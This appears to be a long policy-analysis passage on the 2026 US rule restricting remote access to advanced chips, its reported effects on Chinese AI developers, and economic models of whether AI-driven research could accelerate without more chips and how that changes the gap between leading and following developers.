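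The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however small the shipment and whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these countries because it thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with someone else. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names only the other five countries. In the same summary, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

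Data centres that already rented this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Applying by then isn't enough, according to AnJie Broad. Under the rule, operators that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

BIS will decide on these applications case by case. That is more lenient than its policy on direct sales of the best chips to China, which face a presumption of denial. The interim rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

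Some of the effect may come from caution rather than from the threshold. BIS says in the introduction to the rule that an older control already applied where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster considers such claims about past rentals contestable, but an operator that might already have broken the law has a reason to drop Chinese customers before February. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data centres that non-Chinese companies must account for at least 51% of their business. After the rule came out, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, according to a *Financial Times* report that The Business Times repeats.

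### What fits under the threshold

At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The table compares this cluster with larger ones, also assuming 40% of peak speed.

| Cluster | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s (the threshold) | 2.3 × 10^24 | over 10 years |
| 4,300 B200s (Moonshot's cancelled deal, at an assumed price) | 3 × 10^25 | 10 months |
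| 10,000 H200s (what several Chinese internet companies each obtained) | 3 × 10^25 | 9 to 10 months |
| 100,000 H200s (the most the US allowed each approved Chinese company to buy) | 3 × 10^26 | 1 month |

A cluster at the threshold is useless for a frontier training run, but it has other uses. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, based on its published size and training data. The cluster could repeat that run in about four months, and methods developed since 2024 would produce a stronger model with the same compute. On the assumptions above, it could train a model on all of Anthropic's 200 million suspicious exchanges in under five days. It could also run experiments or serve a moderate number of customers.

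So the rule allows distillation and small-scale research but blocks large pre-training runs without a licence. The lag formula would put a developer limited to one such cluster for 90 days at a time 17 months behind the frontier if efficiency rises threefold a year, and ten months behind if it rises twentyfold. No leading Chinese developer is that limited, because they all have access to some chips in China. The big internet companies can still train sizeable models if they lose their rentals, but a start-up that rents most of its compute would have much less left.

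Much depends on licences. As the last row of the table shows, a single approval on the scale of the H200 licences would be worth more than a hundred times the threshold.

### Early reports from Z.ai and Moonshot

The first accounts of the rule's effects come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, and neither company has confirmed them. Two of these people said Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. One of them said better defences against distillation were partly responsible. This person said Z.ai hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

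A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations said the company rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. If it loses all its overseas compute, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. This person estimated that Kimi K4 could then arrive around mid-2027. Another said Moonshot is trying harder to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their chips for training. Renting in Europe would be of limited help because the 750-chip threshold applies there too.

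The size of Moonshot's estimate is at least plausible. By the lag formula, a developer would be set back six months by losing about three-quarters of its compute if efficiency triples each year, or nine-tenths if efficiency rises twentyfold a year. Either loss is believable for a company that trains mostly on rented foreign chips.

But a six-month delay at Moonshot wouldn't necessarily add six months to the lag of open-weight models, because that lag depends on the best open-weight model, whoever develops it. If Moonshot fell behind, DeepSeek, Xiaomi or a non-Chinese developer could take its place. The estimate also assumes a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened. Existing rentals can continue until 17 February, and some operators may get licences.

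### Is the rule responsible?

The timing of GLM-5.5's release doesn't support reading these reports as proof that chip restrictions work. Z.ai had planned the release for November, the rule took effect on the 19th, and data centres already serving Chinese customers could continue to do so. A model of about 3 trillion parameters due that month should have been nearly finished by then. The source blamed defences against distillation for part of the delay, and mentioned the rule only as a reason for further delay.

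Earlier chip shortages could still have contributed to the delay, since Z.ai had allegedly postponed previous releases for lack of chips. The US government was already tightening its guidance before November, which may also have made data centres more reluctant to rent out chips. GLM-5.5 is about four times as large as the 750-billion-parameter model that Z.ai had been building on, and developers often miss their dates when they scale up that much, even without US restrictions.

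The sources may also have their own reasons for talking. An employee might prefer to blame Washington for a late model, and a company that wants licences for its suppliers benefits if people think the rule is hurting it. The accounts may still be true, but most of the specific claims rest on a single person.

Chan's distinction between the stages of training suggests a way to tell in 2027 whether delays come from defences against distillation or from the shortage of chips. Updates to existing models need little compute and benefit from the answers of other companies' models, so if they come late or improve little, the defences are the more likely reason. New flagships with fresh pre-training need large clusters, so if they are late while updates arrive on time, the chip shortage is the better explanation. The only evidence so far is GLM-5.4, an update built on Z.ai's existing 750-billion-parameter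 model and released on 23 November, after the defences had tightened. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, the defences haven't stopped Z.ai from improving its models, though they may have slowed it down.

Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on rented overseas chips than DeepSeek does, so the rule should delay their next flagship models more. If all three developers' models are delayed by about the same amount, the cause is probably something they share, such as distillation. The comparison is weaker if trouble with Huawei's chips also delays DeepSeek's model, as happened in 2025.

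A delay at Moonshot would first show in January 2027, when its next release is due. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, which gives the six-month interval that Reuters' source described. A Kimi K4 in mid-2027 would not by itself be a sign of delay, because Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 were also a year apart. If Moonshot releases nothing comparable to Kimi K2.5 in early 2027, the interval has grown. Even then, the rule would be an unlikely cause if Moonshot's existing providers had kept its clusters running until February.

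A GLM-5.5 release in December or January would show that the rule had done little to slow Z.ai, whatever held the model up in November. If the release slips to the spring, both explanations remain possible. Licensing decisions would help explain any delays to the later models. If BIS lets Moonshot's suppliers continue and Kimi K4 is still late, the rule can't be the main reason.

### Does the rule help Huawei?

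People who think chip restrictions achieve little can reply that if Moonshot can't spend its money on Nvidia chips in Indonesia, it might spend it on Huawei chips in China. The rule would then delay a few models but give Huawei customers, revenue and engineers who learn to use its chips.

Triolo and Chan both take the possibility seriously, but neither claims it has already happened. Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training, but that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips and software. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems are good enough. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. He thinks developers that have already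 adapted to domestic chips will have a head start, and that the real measure will be how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on those chips.

Huawei currently seems to be short of factory capacity rather than customers, which limits how much the rule helps it. Beijing was already limiting imports of the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, so they had customers even without Moonshot's orders. More demand can't get them ASML's best machines, and new factories and memory plants take years to build. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced factories in other countries, because it removes two of the ways a factory could show that a design wasn't a restricted data-centre chip. That leaves more designers competing for the same limited capacity in China.

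Software, unlike chip production, doesn't depend on factory capacity. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips. Adapting them to Huawei's Ascend chips is slow, and a developer that can rent Nvidia chips has little reason to do it, but one that loses its rentals has to. Once it has a training system that runs reliably on Ascend, it will probably keep using that system even if Washington relaxes the rule, and other Chinese developers may be able to use parts of it. The delay from losing rented chips would come in 2027, and any benefit to China's chip industry would come mostly in later years. Whether that trade is good for the United States depends on how much the months gained in 2027 are worth, which depends partly on what AI systems will be doing by then.

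## Whether AI research can accelerate without more chips

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. If they take over enough of the research, AI progress could keep speeding up without more chips or human researchers. This acceleration, called a software intelligence explosion, is the form of recursive self-improvement that governments would find hardest to stop by limiting chips.

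### How the loop works

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of the AI-testing research group METR, describes a loop in which better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same compute. That model then helps researchers find even better algorithms, which raise capability again.

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder. If the difficulty grows faster than the help from AI, progress slows down even though AI is helping to design better AI. This is an objection to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines.

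An elasticity can express this race as a number. It is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose algorithmic efficiency has doubled since last year. If researchers now also add twice as much efficiency each month as they did then, it is still growing at the same percentage rate. If they add less than twice as much, growth has slowed. If they add more than twice as much, with the same chips and staff, growth is accelerating by itself. The condition for acceleration is therefore an elasticity above 1:

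(direct effect of efficiency on new discoveries) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of efficiency on discovery, without any help from AI, and studies of software and AI research have put it below 1. The second term is the feedback loop, in which efficiency raises AI capability and capability speeds up discovery. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly adds 0.4% to the rate of discovery and also raises capability by 2%. If each 1% of capability adds 0.2% to discovery, the total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows. If each 1% of capability adds 0.4%, the total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2, and progress accelerates.

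The elasticities can change during an acceleration, so it may not last. If a piece of code uses chips at half of their possible speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. AI might also greatly improve one part of training while another part, which it can't improve, takes up a growing share of the total cost.

METR saw something like the first problem when it compared how well AI agents and people could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents were cheaper at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results came from a single run, and newer agents may keep making progress for longer.

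An acceleration could also be limited to some kinds of work. Algorithm design suits AI because a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. A company's models might therefore improve very fast at algorithm design, programming and mathematics, but much more slowly at work where feedback takes months.

### The 15% threshold

The paper applies the condition to real companies by combining three estimates. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has doubled each time effort has doubled. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort in turn, so each point would have to add about 15% to research effort, compounded continuously.

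Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

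The paper says the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Research output also rises by less than staff speed does, because part of the work is running experiments on chips.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on the low estimate that efficiency triples each year. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold rise, and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort may also have been growing tenfold a year, now that companies use so many more AI agents, and that would put the threshold back at 15%. So these figures can't show that the loop is still safely below the threshold.

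### What the companies report

Measuring how much more research a company gets done with a better model would settle whether AI research can accelerate without more chips. Companies mostly publish how much of the work AI does, which is easier to measure.

Anthropic says the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic calculated this share by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it took and rating how far AI had automated it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that outsiders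 can't check the ratings because Anthropic published only the totals.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it implies only a modest gain in speed. If those tasks took no staff time and everyone moved to the remaining 74%, Anthropic would get through the same mixture of work about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks would add to that. The gain grows quickly at higher shares, and at 90% the same calculation gives a tenfold speedup.

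Other measures also rose sharply. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code isn't necessarily more progress. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company presumably wouldn't move that many chips away from experiments unless it thought the AI's work was worth more.

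GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. The overall pace of AI progress hasn't clearly changed. Chan and colleagues, who include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement, in the same month, that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. If the pace had doubled permanently, the frontier would now be gaining about 28 points a year on the ECI, instead of the 14 it has averaged since September 2024.

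### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

Suppose AI gives a company a hundred times as much research labour while its chips for experiments stay the same. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The usual formula for research output, with equal weights on the two inputs, is:

output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

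The table sets compute and the initial labour to 1. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

At 0.5, output can never exceed twice its starting level, because the researchers end up waiting for experiments. At 2, extra labour stays useful because researchers can think harder about which experiments to run, design them better and get more out of each result.

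Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity by looking at how far companies shifted from researchers to compute as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for compute.

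They then allowed for the possibility that researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. Instead of measuring a company's research compute in FLOP, they counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run that compute could run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

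The two estimates use the same data, but one uses the price of a single operation and the other uses the price of a frontier-size experiment. The price of an operation fell steeply, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Buyers who respond to a lower price this way can usually substitute the cheaper thing for other things. But frontier training runs grew faster than prices fell, so a frontier-size experiment became more expensive, even relative to salaries. If companies devoted more of their budgets to these experiments even as the price rose, they probably couldn't do without them.

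Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. Epoch AI instead estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

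The first estimate is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices another way, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. With an elasticity below 1, their model allows an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have started one without AI, which they think is fairly implausible.

The choice between the two models depends on whether small experiments predict what will work at full size. Barnett's catalogue suggests that they often do, while Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the most valuable improvements help mainly at large scale. AI might also become better than people at learning from small experiments. If it could reliably predict the results of a frontier run from tests a thousandth of the size, the compute for one full-sized experiment would be enough for a thousand useful ones. Whitfill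 and Wu assume this ability stays constant, so even their second estimate doesn't rule out that AI could accelerate research by needing less evidence than people do.

If scale matters that much, a shortage of training compute could stop the loop too. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme case in which capability on a fixed stock of chips eventually stops rising, however good the algorithms get.

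### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, leaves experiments out and asks when AI labour can replace human labour in research. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks are too hard for today's AI, however many copies a company runs. A simple count of researchers misses this because it assumes that enough beginners can match one brilliant scientist. In the model, two things therefore have to improve quickly enough.

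Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it rises too slowly, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, and progress is limited by how fast people finish theirs. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per chip on the tasks it has taken over. If it rises too slowly, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and each task gets less computing power. Extra capability can't make up for too little efficiency, or the reverse.

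Tadepalli compares each kind of improvement with the growth in research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. A return above 1 means that doubling research effort produces more improvement than is needed to keep progress from slowing.

The estimated return for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It comes from a weighted average of four studies, which put efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year.

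For capability, the return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Based on how long people took on METR's tasks, each doubling appears to let AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. But that 60% depends on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4.

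Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the capability condition held, so slow efficiency gains prevented an acceleration. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on how wide each input's range is. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations.

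This is consistent with the calculation that put the loop below its threshold, because a loop that is too weak now could still become strong enough. That calculation tested whether the help AI gives today is enough to sustain an acceleration, while Tadepalli asks where recent rates of improvement would eventually lead if they continued.

A more important limitation is that Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those used for training models or for experiments. It therefore can't show that research would accelerate if a company's total number of chips were fixed. If the model counts experimental compute as part of research effort, effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for acceleration.

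Once AI can do all of the research, only the efficiency condition remains. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return in three areas of AI research. At those values, with no other obstacle, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They also note that frontier training runs can take three months or more, which would slow the loop unless developers found ways to improve models without retraining them.

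### What a limit on the leaders' own chips would do

Current chip restrictions target Chinese developers, but the leading American companies could face limits too. Governments might agree on a limit to slow AI down, or the companies might run out of electricity, money or places to build. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

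If compute is the bottleneck, a limit on chips would delay self-improvement a great deal. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that better algorithms come only from experimental compute, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration. The growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. Under OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than it would without the slowdown. These dates are probably too late, because AI has advanced faster than the trend the paper started from, but the proportional relationship doesn't depend on them.

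As with followers, slower growth eventually causes more delay than a single cut. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, estimated that AI would become able to complete month-long tasks 0.6 years later if its current horizon were halved, and 4.8 years later if each doubling took twice as long.

The table gives a rough comparison of the two cases. Chan and colleagues mention extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, about 18 months away. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, as in the earlier lag calculation. In the middle column, algorithms improve only through experiments on chips. In the last column, they improve only through the work of researchers, human or AI, and keep improving at today's rate regardless of chip supply.

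| Limit on the leaders' chips | Delay if algorithms depend on compute | Delay if algorithms depend on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Stock halved once, then normal growth | 5 months | 3 months |
| Growth cut from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year | 18 months | 8 months |
| Stock frozen | decades | at most 26 months |

In the middle column, two years of frozen chips would produce only about four months' worth of ordinary progress. Companies could partly offset the slowdown by moving chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI could gain about five months by roughly doubling its research compute, using the half of its compute that served customers in 2025. It would then lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

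Even if researchers can fully replace experimental compute, a freeze that starts now could delay the leaders by up to two years, because most of the growth in effective compute still comes from chips. The real delay would be shorter, since AI would increasingly speed up the search for algorithms. After that, the freeze would do much less. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough chips to run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. Halving its chips at that point would halve the number of AI researchers, but if efficiency triples each year, the number would recover in less than eight months. In Tadepalli's model, the size of the chip stock affects when an acceleration begins but not whether one does, because it doesn't enter either condition.

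A limit on chips would be most effective if compute is the bottleneck, but in that case research couldn't accelerate indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips anyway. AI would make research faster for a while, and then the supply of chips would limit the pace again. If AI systems can keep accelerating research without more chips, a limit has to begin before they take over most of the work, and the resulting delay is months or perhaps a couple of years.

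Tadepalli suggests that governments concerned about an explosion should slow efficiency gains instead. Reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion at the central estimate, but at the top of the interval the reduction would have to be about 60%. A government would also have to find out what algorithms a company was using, which is much harder than counting its chips.

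## How the gap changes once AI speeds up AI research

The leading closed developers will probably be the first to have AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because they have the best models and the most chips. An open-weight developer four months behind them could stay four months behind or end up more than two years behind.

### A worked example

Suppose the follower is four months behind when the leader's pace triples, and the leader keeps up that pace for 12 months. By the end of the year, the leader has made as much progress as either developer used to make in 36 months. To reach the same level, the follower has to make 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace, because it started four months further back.

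Suppose a leader triples its research pace with AI and reaches a given capability level in 12 months, while a follower starts 4 months behind. If the follower continues at its old pace, it needs 40 months and arrives 28 months after the leader. If it also triples its pace on reaching the leader's starting level, it needs 4 months to get there and 12 for the rest, so it is still 4 months behind. If scarce chips limit its speed-up to 1.5-fold, the rest takes 24 months, and it arrives 16 months after the leader.

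The table shows where each follower stands when the leader's 12 months end. It converts old months into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the recent average of 14 points a year. The gap at the start was about 5 points.

| Follower's pace from the leader's starting level on | Gap in ECI points | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 33 | 9 months | 28 months |
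| 1.5 times | 28 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 3 times | 14 | 4 months | 4 months |

Measuring the lag in the usual way would hide most of the change. Researchers would report that the slowest follower was nine months behind, but that follower would need 28 months to close the gap, which would be about twice as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

In general:

forward-looking lag = starting lag + length of the acceleration × (leader's speed-up ÷ follower's speed-up − 1)

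Halving the starting lag to two months brings each follower's arrival forward by only two months, while doubling the follower's speed-up from 1.5 to 3 brings it forward by 12 months. So the result depends mostly on whether the follower's own loop starts and how much compute the follower can give it.

### How much research the follower's chips can do

AI systems that do research run on chips, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can run about a tenth as many copies of an equally efficient model. The follower would still get more than a tenth of the speed-up, because extra researchers have diminishing returns. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027), estimates that a thousand times as much top research talent would make progress only 25 times as fast, because the researchers would have to wait for experiments.

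If smaller increases follow the same curve, a leader needs about 10.5 times its human research labour to triple its pace. A follower with an equal human staff and a tenth of the chips would roughly double its research labour and work 1.4 times as fast. The 1.5-fold speedup in the example is therefore close to what a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips might achieve.

This calculation changes if the company with fewer chips also has a smaller staff. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian. With a tenth of Anthropic's chips, it could run twice as many AI researchers per human, so its research might speed up by a larger factor, though from a slower starting pace. But those AI researchers would also need chips for experiments, and Qian writes that compute shortages already leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas.

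Money could widen the gap further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a second loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips produce better models. Together the two loops could sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not. A chip restriction breaks the second loop for the follower, because a developer that can't buy foreign chips can spend its extra revenue only on domestic ones, if it can get any.

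### Models that stay inside the company

A company whose AI does valuable research has less reason to sell access to it. The chips that serve customers could run the AI on research instead, and competitors can train their own models on any answer a customer receives.

If the leader in the example released nothing during its 12 months, the follower would match the best public model in month 4. The measured lag would then be zero, even though the leader's private model would be about 14 ECI points ahead. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 appeared to catch up in July 2026 partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models, since the legal position of models with dangerous abilities was unclear. This is an outsider's guess, but nobody outside the companies could have ruled it out with benchmarks.

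Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from distilling it or learning from it which research directions worked. But the leader loses revenue, so it is more likely to delay its best models or sell weaker versions than to stop selling. scaling01 thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, a follower that distils Fable 5 would be learning from Mythos Preview only indirectly.

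Followers might become secretive too. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China combines most of its AI chips in one national project. A government that thought its models could decide a contest with the United States would have little reason to let anyone download them. Open-weight models could then fall much further behind, even while China as a whole kept up.

### What would let a follower keep up

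The example assumes that the follower gets none of the leader's new methods early. If it got all of them immediately, acceleration would shorten the lag, because faster growth in algorithmic efficiency shortens the lag in the formula based on compute alone. If efficiency rose 27-fold a year instead of threefold (three times the pace on a logarithmic scale), a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be less than six months behind instead of ten.

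The truth probably lies between these cases. The AI Futures Project expects methods to keep leaking, partly because companies hire each other's researchers. It thinks a company could stop most leaks only with measures that would slow its own work, such as isolating researchers on a military base, which would lead many to quit. AIs don't change employers, though, so fewer methods may leak as they take over more of the research. A follower's AIs might also rediscover methods, especially once they know that something works.

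Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that improves through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month, so the follower speeds up whenever the leader pulls away, even without AI researchers of its own. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Fitting the model to those two numbers implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, so tripling its own research would at first raise its total pace by less than 40%.

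A follower can also steal the leader's weights. The war game that accompanies AI 2027 starts with China running a stolen copy of an American model that codes better than any human. Suppose the 1.5-fold follower in the example steals the leader's weights in month 6. It gains the 18 old months of progress the leader has made so far, and reaches the leader's final level 6 months late instead of 16. But it doesn't gain the leader's chips, so it immediately starts to fall behind again. The AI Futures Project's scenario goes roughly this way. China steals both methods and weights, but stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never quite closes the gap.

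Open-weight models that can do AI research would help every follower at once. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at the frontier of KernelBench, a test of writing programs that use AI chips efficiently. Such programs speed up experiments, which helps developers with few chips the most. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and use it for this, but the leaders gain less because their own models are as good or better.

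Such sharing might start a loop of self-improvement that no single company could sustain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. The number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further improvements get harder. Above 1, gains build on each other from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they die away. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gets a boost of 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they reach 1.1, and both accelerate. Improvements can spread through downloadable research models, so a government that wanted to prevent an acceleration would have to consider open releases as well as the leading companies.

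The leader could also slow down by choice, as Amodei proposes. The last column of the table shows how long each follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped at month 12. Gan's result suggests that the leader can stop for longer than the follower's lag. If most of the follower's progress comes from the leader, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. But the catch-up time depends heavily on compute. A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

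The effect of a slowdown also depends on its timing. In Gan's simulations, a monthly cap on the risk a leader may take lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. This is because the cap slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are very capable and an unrestrained follower can catch up. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they are not estimates for any country.

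### The same delay in a slow world and a fast one

If AI does not speed up AI research, chip restrictions cause a limited delay. The lag formula gave five to ten months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and the delay shrinks if China's chip factories catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre. Strict enforcement, including controls on chipmaking equipment, might put that off until the late 2030s.

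Once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of the same length covers more progress. Moonshot reportedly expects to need six more months between releases if it loses its overseas chips. Six months of progress is 7 ECI points at the recent pace and 21 at three times that pace. The chip shortage also makes the follower late in reaching the level at which its own loop can start, and then slows the loop. In the example, the slower loop adds 12 months of delay, three times the starting lag.

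The date of an acceleration therefore matters. One in 2027 or 2028 would come while China is short of chips, but by the 2030s restrictions may have pushed Chinese developers towards domestic chips that are ready just in time. The AI Futures Project accepts that China would be in a strong position then. In the slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario posted on the forum LessWrong, China takes a narrow lead by producing more compute and using AI more widely.

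AI Futures Project's own forecasts have moved towards the later date. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did, largely because it predicted that AI would help less before then. Progress in 2026 gives some reason to think the forecasts moved too far, since Chan and colleagues now cite extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

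### Whether a short lead lasts

Acceleration alone doesn't make a small lead insurmountable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that people who expect one actor to dominate commonly believe that whoever first automates AI research could turn "even a small lead" into an insurmountable one. But if two developers had the same chips and methods and one was four months behind, both would go through the same acceleration, four months apart. The difference between their models would grow enormously as progress sped up, but the follower would still reach each level, including any eventual ceiling, four months after the leader.

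The lead therefore lasts only if the follower has fewer chips or worse methods, or if the leader uses its months ahead to hold the follower back. How much the leader could do in those months depends on how much AI progress can happen in that time.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by the research group Forethought, models AI progress after AI takes over AI research, with no increase in chips. It gives a roughly 40% chance that at least three years of progress at the recent pace would fit into four months or less, and a 10% chance that ten years would. In those cases, the leader would be at least three years' worth of progress ahead by the time a follower four months behind handed its own research over to AI. The estimate depends on how far efficiency can rise before it reaches a limit. Forethought assumes it can rise by another 6 to 16 factors of ten, and says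 that this "involves a fair amount of guesswork".

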